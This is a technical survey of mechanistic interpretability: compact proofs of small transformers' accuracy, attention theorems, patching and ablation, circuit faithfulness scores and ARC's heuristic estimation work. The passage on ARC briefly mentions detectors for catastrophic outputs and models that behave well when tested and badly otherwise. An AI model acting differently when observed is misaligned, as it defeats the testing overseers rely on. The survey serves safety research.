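# Formal guarantees and empirical practice in mechanistic interpretability

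## Claims about a network's insides and the kinds of support they can have

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, are set by an automatic training process. Its engineers can therefore run it on any input and still not know how it solves its task. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's aim as reverse engineering the network into a full account of what it computes, if possible as explicit as pseudocode. Safety motivates much of the work, since tests of a system's outputs cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Some of the field's results are theorems or computer-checked bounds. Most are empirical regularities, patterns that researchers found in the cases they tested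 and expect, without proof, in others.

### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, and each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, and each entry in it is called a neuron.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Each layer usually has two components. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head computes a score for every token it can read from, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the function that does this is called softmax), and sums information from the tokens in those proportions. To say that a head "attends to" a token means only that the token gets a large weight. The other component, the multilayer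 perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with some rescaling left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and $h_\ell$ the total after layer $\ell$. Because the total is a sum, researchers can isolate one component's contribution, or take it out.

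A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations and may use, such as "this text is in French". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (cats and cars, in an example from Bereska and Gavves), so researchers mostly look for features elsewhere, especially in directions in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are such directions. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers still define these terms differently. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that do not decompose further, while Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and affect behaviour associated with it. A theorem about features under one definition may not hold under the other.

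### A small example, and four ways to examine it

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The head's attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, and the head copies whatever it attends to to the output. At that ratio, the 50 in the list 50, 49, 49, 49 gets a little over half of the weight.

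A natural summary would be "this network outputs the largest number in the list because it attends to large numbers." This sentence contains three claims: that the network outputs the largest number, that it gives large numbers high attention weights, and that these weights cause the outputs.

Researchers have four common tools for testing claims like this one. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a feature from activations. If a probe could read the largest number from the network's last activation, the information would be present there, but the network might not use it.

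Ablation replaces part of the computation with a fixed, averaged or random value. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position in the list. Average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so these networks hardly depend on the order of the numbers.

Patching replaces an activation, or another intermediate result, with the one that the network computes on a different input. Suppose the network reads 5, 9, 12, 7 and correctly outputs 12. On the list 40, 9, 12, 7 its head attends to the first position. Put those attention weights into the run on the original list, and the head should now copy the 5. If the output does change from 12 to 5, that is direct evidence for the "because". Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of patching a component as a difference,

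$$S = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)),$$

where $Y$ is some score of the output, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the other input and $M$ the component's value.

The fourth tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, which people or other models label based on the inputs that activate it. Researchers use SAEs on language models, where nobody knows in advance which features to look for.

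These tools support claims of different strength. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the tools by the kind of causal question each can answer. Probes and SAE labels establish correlations. Ablation and patching establish that a change inside the network changes the output, on the inputs tested. Neither kind of result shows that a researcher has found the only mechanism. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% (95% interval 44–63%) used wording that could be read as stronger than the method allowed, typically by reporting a patching result as "the circuit". An AI model did the main coding with human oversight, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% when other models coded the same claims, so the figure is uncertain. It measures how claims are worded, and Joshi and colleagues warn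 against taking it as a sign that the underlying findings are wrong.

### Four kinds of support

**A proof about one trained network.** There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues did this and got an average of 0.9992. They also built compact proofs, which use knowledge of the network's workings to avoid checking every list but give weaker bounds. The exhaustive proof settles the assertion about outputs but not the explanation of how the network produces them, since a network that produced the same outputs in a quite different way would get the same result. The assertion about attention can also be proved or disproved. Apart from a small correction for position, the head's scores fit in a 64-by-64 table, and anyone can check whether they rise along each row.

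**A theorem about a class of models.** Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention of the ordinary kind must spread out as lists get longer. The argument is short. Suppose all of a head's scores lie within a range of width $\delta$. Softmax divides the scores by a constant $\theta$, the temperature, exponentiates them, and divides each result by the sum of all $n$. No item can then get a weight above

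$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{\delta/\theta},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The scores do stay within a fixed range if the vocabulary is finite and every layer is continuous.

A network with a single head will make errors on long enough lists. If such a list contains one 9 and otherwise only 8s, the weight on the 9 falls below the smallest difference that the computer's number format can register, and the head's output is the same as for a list of only 8s. The network must then give both lists the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The weight shrinks quickly. At the ratio of 3.4 from the small example, one 50 among ninety-nine 49s would get about 3% of the weight. So "it outputs the largest number because it attends to large numbers" cannot be true of such a network at every length, however well it is trained.

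**A measured result with an error estimate.** Veličković and colleagues trained a single-head network to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384; guessing would give 10%. The theorem predicts failure at some length, but only the measurement shows the length at which it begins.

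An error estimate has to match the claim it supports. Gross and colleagues report their 0.9992 with a spread of 0.0015 across 151 training runs; there is no sampling error, because they tested every list. Nobody can test a language model on every input, so the choice of inputs becomes another source of error. Méloux and colleagues treat the effect of patching a component as a random quantity that depends on which inputs the researcher draws. They redrew the test set 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and found substantially different circuits. Researchers seldom report this kind of uncertainty. For the claim about the largest number, good practice would be to patch attention weights between many random pairs of lists and report the share of outputs that change as predicted, with an interval around it.

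In **a demonstration on chosen examples**, a researcher might show the attention weights on a handful of lists, with the largest number in each getting the most weight. Veličković and colleagues include such a picture for their network. At 16 items, the head's weight is clearly concentrated on the largest, but further panels show it spreading out as the set repeatedly doubles in size. A reader who saw only the first panel would infer a false general rule. Demonstrations are still useful because a single list on which the head attends to the largest number but the network outputs another would refute the claim that the network always finds the largest number by attending to it.

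### What a guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a statement proved for every case in a stated domain, given stated premises. It can fail to apply because of the statement, the domain, or the premises.

The theorem of Veličković and colleagues assumes a temperature above zero, a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, and attention weights that cover the whole list and sum to one. They name designs it does not cover, including attention that picks a single item and attention restricted to a short window. Some premises can be weakened. The spreading argument needs a finite vocabulary only to keep the scores within a range, and a bounded interval does that too. The argument therefore still works when item priorities are drawn from anywhere between 0 and 1, as in their own experiment.

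A guarantee about a network holds only for the inputs and conditions it assumes. The networks of Gross and colleagues accept exactly four numbers, so a theorem about ever longer lists does not apply to them. Their accuracy figure of 0.9992 assumes that all lists are equally likely. Under that assumption, only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below about 7, for which the copying step is unreliable. A user whose lists were all of this sort could see far more errors than the figure suggests, even though the proof would still be correct. For the same reason, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, has to specify the setting it covers.

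A proved conclusion may be too weak to be useful, or may answer a different question from the one asked. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and found that the range of scores within a head averaged 5.7 and reached 14.8. At a temperature of 1, the average range caps any one token's weight at about 7%. For the widest range, the formula gives a cap far above 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two senses of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. A proof about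 outputs addresses only behavioural faithfulness.

Experiments also rest on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for patching: the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. They chose the ten papers by hand, and one person did the coding. A follow-up on 30 papers used only titles and abstracts, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The audit therefore shows that some well-known papers lack one, but does not measure how common this is.

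### Experiments on a mathematical object

Interpretability researchers, unlike physicists or biologists, can reasonably be asked why they run experiments instead of proving things, because a trained network is a function written out in full. They have every weight, can repeat any run exactly, and can change any intermediate number as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. It studies formal objects, as algebra does, but uses the methods of natural science, in which researchers observe, conjecture, and try to refute. In their words, interpretability researchers "pursue empirical methods to understand formalism", whereas natural scientists use mathematics to describe what they observe.

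Size explains much of this. Checking every input is easy when the input is four numbers below 64, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. The other reason is that a question like "Which algorithm does this network use?" has no mathematical meaning until somebody defines what using an algorithm means, and researchers have proposed more than one definition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adopt the philosopher Karl Popper's view that explanatory theories can be refuted but never proved true. This seems too strong as a general rule for networks. Popper had in mind laws with unlimited instances, but the claim that a network outputs the largest of four numbers has 16,777,216 instances, and a computer can check them all. The view fits much better when an explanation uses terms without an agreed definition or covers too many inputs to enumerate,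 and most published explanations of language models do both.

Formal guarantees can fail to support empirical practice in three ways. A theorem's premises may not hold in real models, as when a designer replaces ordinary attention with a kind that the spreading theorem does not cover. A theorem may concern a different claim from the one researchers make, as when they use a proof that a network is accurate in place of an explanation of why it is accurate. Or there may be no theorem. The field's core hypotheses, including the linear representation hypothesis, have guided years of experiments, but Barez and colleagues describe them as "not yet rigorously proven".

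## Proving a lower bound on a trained network's accuracy

Proving a network's accuracy by running it on every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues estimate that this method takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations for each small transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers. For twenty numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Compact proofs avoid most of this checking, but they give only a lower bound on accuracy.

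A compact proof concerns the average performance of one trained network, with fixed weights, over all inputs. This differs from most earlier formal guarantees for neural networks. Researchers in formal verification usually prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the output. Learning theorists prove generalisation bounds, which hold with high probability for whatever network a training procedure produces.

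### A program and an argument

The theorem always has the same form:

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b.$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ an input, $l$ the right answer, and $D$ the distribution that inputs and answers come from. The function $f$ scores each output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. In the four-number case, $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and all lists are equally likely, so $\bar{s}$ is the accuracy.

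A program, $C$, reads the network's weights and returns a number. A mathematical argument, $Q$, shows that this number never exceeds the true average score, whatever the weights are. Running $C$ on the trained network gives the lower bound $b$, and the proof consists of $Q$ and the record of that run. Because $Q$ is short compared with even the list of weights, the length of the proof is effectively the number of operations $C$ performs.

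$Q$ covers every network of the given design, including networks that do not work the way the researchers believe. Their interpretation only determines which calculations $C$ does in full and which it replaces with a worst-case assumption. A mistaken interpretation therefore makes the bound weak, but never false. $Q$ concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Gross and colleagues describe the extra steps needed to account for rounding but leave them for later work.

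"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" judges a proof by its length and by its tightness, $b/\bar{s}$, the ratio of the proven lower bound to the network's actual accuracy. An empty proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%, while brute force reaches a tightness of 1 but gives the longest proof. Interpretation is useful if it allows a proof that is shorter than brute force and tighter than the empty proof.

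### From sixteen million lists to a few tables

The network for four numbers gives its answer at the last position. It has so few parts that three tables of 64 by 64 entries describe nearly everything it does. The first contains the attention score from each possible last number to each possible number in the list. The second shows how much the head raises the score of each possible answer when it attends to a given number. The third covers the direct path, through which the last number affects the answer without involving the head. Two smaller tables add the effects of position.

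Gross and colleagues read the algorithm off these tables in one network and checked it on all 151. The rows of the score table are almost identical, and the scores in each row rise with the number attended to. They confirmed this with a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns and gives each a strength. The strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the second. In each row of the copying table, the largest entry is the one for the attended number itself, except for numbers below about 7. The entries for the direct path are small.

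The first shortcut needs little of this. A head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of two wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Take the list 50, 12, 31, 7. Suppose the network is right on every list that keeps the 50 and the final 7 and uses only one of the remaining numbers, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 or 50, 31, 31, 7. Then it is right on the original list too. $C$ therefore only has to examine lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The argument requires some care because the attention weights depend on each other. A naive version that allows all the weight to go to the worst number proves a lower bound of only 0% on accuracy.

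The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of the list's length. This cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and gives an average accuracy bound of 95.3%. Gross and colleagues reused it on networks for longer lists of five, ten and twenty numbers, where it gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes.

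A proof of less than cubic length requires the full interpretation. In the network they studied most closely, the wrong number can favour a wrong answer over the right one by about 43 units if the head gives it full weight, while copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. But attention falls by a factor of about 3.4 for each step down in size. Relative to the largest number's contribution, the harm is therefore still about 13 units from a number one below the largest, but only 1.1 from three below and 0.3 from four below. Once the other numbers are far enough from the largest, $C$ can assume the worst ones instead of checking each possibility. The proof states how large this gap has to be in each case, usually between 1 and 5. Finding the gaps is slow, but the proof's length includes only the work of checking them, which is fast. $C$ counts lists with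 closer numbers as errors, and these make up about 6.9% of all lists.

Bounding parts of the calculation separately also saves computation, but it can make the bound much looser. Suppose one part of the network adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives −10, because the first part's worst case is $y=0$ and the second's is $y=10$. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of one part into the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, their best sub-cubic bound falls by half.

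| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| The same without moving averages | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Attention scores simplified | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Direct path simplified, careful error bound | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Direct path simplified, crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 2¹³ |

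The lowest figure amounts to about 57 of the 16,777,216 lists. Its proof uses the same simplification as the proof of the 0.633 above it, and the two differ only in how they bound what the simplification leaves out.

### Worst-case ablation

A compact proof in effect ablates the unexplained part of a network by replacing it with the values that would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation, zeroing the position-dependent scores, had left accuracy practically unchanged. A proof cannot drop these scores on that evidence, so $C$ keeps them and assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

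The researchers measure how much a proof leaves to such checking by counting its unexplained dimensions, the free parameters that someone would still need to fill in to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed by the proof were right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ parameters. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the tables, or about 2¹⁴. Across the 102 versions of $C$ that they built (brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic ones), shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The copying table was the one part they could not shorten, and also the part they understood least. They could see that the head copies, but not how it does so with activations of only 32 numbers.

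They also tested whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound at a given length. Some of their proofs treat the score table as if it consisted of its strongest pattern alone, which is closer to the truth in some networks than in others. For one family of proofs the fitted line was

$$b/\bar{s} = 0.00020\, r + 0.44,$$

where $r$ is the strength of the first pattern divided by that of the second. An increase in $r$ from 500 to 750 thus goes with an increase in tightness of 0.05. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and for 22–42% in the experiments with longer lists or a larger vocabulary. That is a moderate correlation, and Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

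When all the proofs are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. These proofs are also much shorter, and a shorter description usually loses more information. A loose bound is therefore a sign of a poor interpretation only when compared with the bound from a proof of similar length. With that condition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for grading explanations found by any method, because the tightness of the bound and the shortness of the proof together reward accuracy and simplicity.

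### How small errors ruin a bound

Suppose an explanation of a network leaves out 100 small effects, each of which shifts the score of the right answer by 0.01 up or down. If the signs are independent, the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1.$$

If the right answer leads by 0.5, the chance that the 100 shifts wipe out the lead is about three in ten million. A proof that uses only the size of each shift has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1.0. It therefore can't guarantee that the right answer keeps its lead, even though it almost always does in practice.

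A proof could use the smaller figure if it first established that the effects are independent. But the weights of a trained network are fixed, so the proof would have to show how the effects are correlated across the possible inputs, which usually requires the computation it was meant to avoid.

Something similar happens in the network for four numbers. Its score table is the product of four matrices (tables of weights). Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. The product of these remainders shifts the scores within a row by at most 1.85, about a quarter of the step of roughly 7 by which the score rises from one number to the next. This figure comes from multiplying the matrices in full, which takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. The best bound the researchers found without doing so was 5.67. A standard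 shortcut, multiplying together the largest strengths of the four remainders, gave about 43. A method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97. A cruder shortcut that takes a similar amount of computation, based on the sum of the squared entries of each matrix, gave 2,732, which is equivalent to about 390 steps, while the whole vocabulary spans only 63.

With the careful bounds on both the scores and the direct path, the proved lower bound on this network's accuracy was 0.635. Switching to the method that gave 97 for the scores lowered it to 0.293.

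The problem should get worse with depth. If each layer multiplied the possible error by three, as the best bound here does, ten layers would multiply it by about 59,000. Better interpretation may not help, because Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why noise fails to build up. However, some of the noise in their trained network seems to have structure. When they replaced the remainders with random values, the largest shift averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real 1.85.

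### Group operations and modular addition

The method has worked on two other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn the multiplication table of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The paper's main example is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The network takes two reorderings, $x$ and $y$, and outputs the combined reordering, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

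Two groups of researchers had already explained such networks, and their explanations differed. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had overlooked. The network's score for a candidate answer $z$ depends, to a good approximation, only on

$$x^{-1} z\, y^{-1},$$

where $x^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $x$. For the right answer, this expression is always the reordering that changes nothing. In an idealised network where the pattern holds exactly, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and one calculation covers them all. The checking program builds this idealised network, computes its margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can stray from the ideal ones. It counts an input as correct if the margin is large enough to survive.

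The program ran three times as fast as brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful bound that improved on brute force from either of the two earlier explanations. This gives a reason, other than taste, to think that both explanations left something out, though it does not refute them, since a better program might extract more from them.

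*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that networks for this task represent numbers as angles on a circle. They had also run the MLP in one type of network on every input and found that it doubles an angle, turning half of $a+b$ into $a+b$. This method shows what the MLP computes but not how.

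Each of the MLP's 512 neurons applies a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons divide into clusters, one for each of a few frequencies $k$. Each neuron shifts the incoming angle by its own amount $\phi$ and the outgoing angle by almost exactly $2\phi$. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum over a cluster approximates an integral:

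$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a+b$, the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in numerical integration.

This reading leads to a short proof, which handles the linear part of the ReLU separately. The slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2, so the width of a rectangle limits its error. Adding up the 512 limits gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. In the network studied most closely, the true error was 3–5% of the integral's average size, and the proved bound was 48–70%, which is non-vacuous because it is below 100%. The bound is loose because the worst case ignores that the errors from too many rectangles in one place and too few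 in the next partly cancel. Of 151 networks trained in the same way, 100 had matching frequencies throughout, and in those 100 the approximation was good for 82% of the frequencies.

Yip and colleagues bound the error in the MLP's approximation of an integral, not how often the network is right. With only 3,481 input pairs, its accuracy is easy to find by checking them all. Their work also showed that the earlier account was incomplete. The formula for this type of network explained 86% of the variation in its output scores, while the formula for a supposedly different type explained 98%. The difference came from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which compensates where the first works poorly.

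The networks in these three studies have a single layer or a single hidden layer. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether such proofs can scale, and argue that the answer depends largely on whether faithful interpretations of large models are possible. Researchers have also sought other guarantees for larger networks. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that circuits in vision models agree with the full network over a region of inputs.

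### Presuming independence

Random testing is a strong alternative to proof for measuring average accuracy. Testing any network on ten thousand random lists is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, without understanding how the network works. On lists of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 99.5% by sampling, while the proof guarantees at least 88.4%. Ten thousand tests reveal little about a failure that happens once in a million runs, but a guarantee of 88.4% does not rule out such a failure either.

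Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, an idea from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). Mathematicians have long used informal arguments of this kind. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. They are not independent, because $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is, and correcting for this doubles the estimate. Further corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it to about one in 145. Each correction improves the estimate without proving anything about primes.

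The aim is an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that applies this reasoning to any mathematical quantity. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states the principle that the estimator presumes two quantities are independent unless someone supplies an argument that they are not. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes starting with the assumption of independence everywhere and revising the estimate as dependencies become known. No formal system for such arguments existed when Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote, and they presented constructing one as an open problem.

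For the 100 small effects, the estimator would give a typical sum of 0.1 and a tiny chance of a wrong answer. This is reasonable unless a hidden cause gives all the effects the same sign on certain inputs. The estimate changes if someone points out that cause, but otherwise it is wrong with no sign of the error. For the matrices in the network for four numbers, treating the remainders as random values gives a largest shift of 1.31, about 30% below the truth. The best worst-case bound, 5.67, is about three times the truth. The estimate is closer, but it is unsafe to use as a bound because it is too low.

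### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has since built its programme around such estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates their appeal with a detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the alarm has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. The organisation hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output this way, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. In an earlier project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did.

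The programme rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. In its first version, it holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, from which an estimator can work out the network's average output about as well as sampling can. In the time that sampling needs for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, the estimator should satisfy

$$\big(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}_x[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}_x[M(x)],$$

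where the right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have on average. As the Alignment Research Center points out, this version has a hole: the explanation could simply contain the answer. In the corrected version the network takes a second input, a context, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts, which are too many to list.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which the organisation has not managed to define formally. Roughly, its estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose the estimator has an uninformative explanation and starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only by the share of all inputs that it has checked, which is almost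 nothing. If the network always outputs 1, the estimate stays badly wrong until someone explains why. The rule is meant for models that behave well when tested and badly otherwise.

So far the principle has held up in simple cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with MLPs whose weights are random, as they are before training. Without running the network, its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, the means, variances, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the activations. For a given depth and error, its running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor equal to the network's width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions beat sampling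 across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations. They also estimated some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with a relative error under 30%. However, they often took longer to run than sampling because their code was not optimised for the hardware.

The theorem behind these results bounds the error averaged over random draws of the weights, so the estimate could be far off for any one network. A compact proof instead gives a bound that holds for the specific network, though the bound may be weak.

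Wu and colleagues' checking program must verify every claim in the explanation, because accepting a false one could push the bound above the true accuracy. In contrast, the Alignment Research Center accepts explanations that the estimator can't verify. Training may have selected weights with an improbable property that a record of the training would reveal but no short argument about the finished weights could establish. Any assurance then depends on the process that produced the explanation.

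The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account, acknowledges that estimates built on heuristic assumptions can be terrible. It responds with another conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, under which every bad failure of such an estimate has a structural reason that the estimator can use once somebody provides it. Finding that reason from the weights alone may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled too. The plan is therefore to watch the training and record structure as it forms.

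Nobody has yet shown that this works. The algorithm for random MLPs keeps the statistics that matter most when weights are random, but other statistics may matter more in a trained network. The same researcher at the Alignment Research Center says the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to an estimator.

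## Circuits: agreement measured on samples and agreement proved over a region

If a circuit produces a behaviour, the rest of the network should hardly matter for it. Researchers test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the output with the full network's, nearly always on a sample of inputs. A method published in February 2026 instead proves agreement for every input in a region, though so far only for small vision models.

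### Scores on sampled prompts

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a set of heads that they held responsible. They scored this circuit by how far it preserves the right name's lead over the wrong one:

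$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}]}{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}]} \times 100\%.$$

$M$ gives the full network's logits (scores) for the two names, and $F$ gives the logits after ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts containing three different names, which removes information about who is who but keeps what all the prompts share. The circuit scored 87%.

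*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole components. Ablating connections instead, which fits their hypothesis better, raised the median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating at every position in the text, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the score. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gives a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the 87% is a poor guide to any one prompt.

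Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the computation, while patching in its value from another input changes nothing. The connection belongs to the circuit only if tracking positions counts as part of the task. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by patching but defined the correct circuit by zeroing, and they concluded that three automatic circuit-finding methods failed on this network. All three methods recovered the circuit perfectly when patching was used for both. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation procedure is known, and the seven earlier studies that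 Miller and colleagues surveyed all used different procedures.

### Causal scrubbing

These scores test which parts of a network matter, but not what those parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter sampled test that checks both. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network.

Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second number, D computes whether either is, and the third number and component C play no role. If this is right, A's activation on the list 5, 6, 7 can be replaced with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any list. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes every swap the hypothesis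 permits, all at once, with randomly chosen inputs. Any dependence the hypothesis leaves out can then show up as a loss of performance.

Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where the intact model scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%, two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the full version recovered 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer language model, this account recovered 35%. Adding more routes for information to the account raised the figure to 86%.

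A wrong hypothesis can still pass if two features always occur together in the data, because the test cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out a component that works against the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later described the main contribution as negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the known explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under the test.

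### Three guarantees

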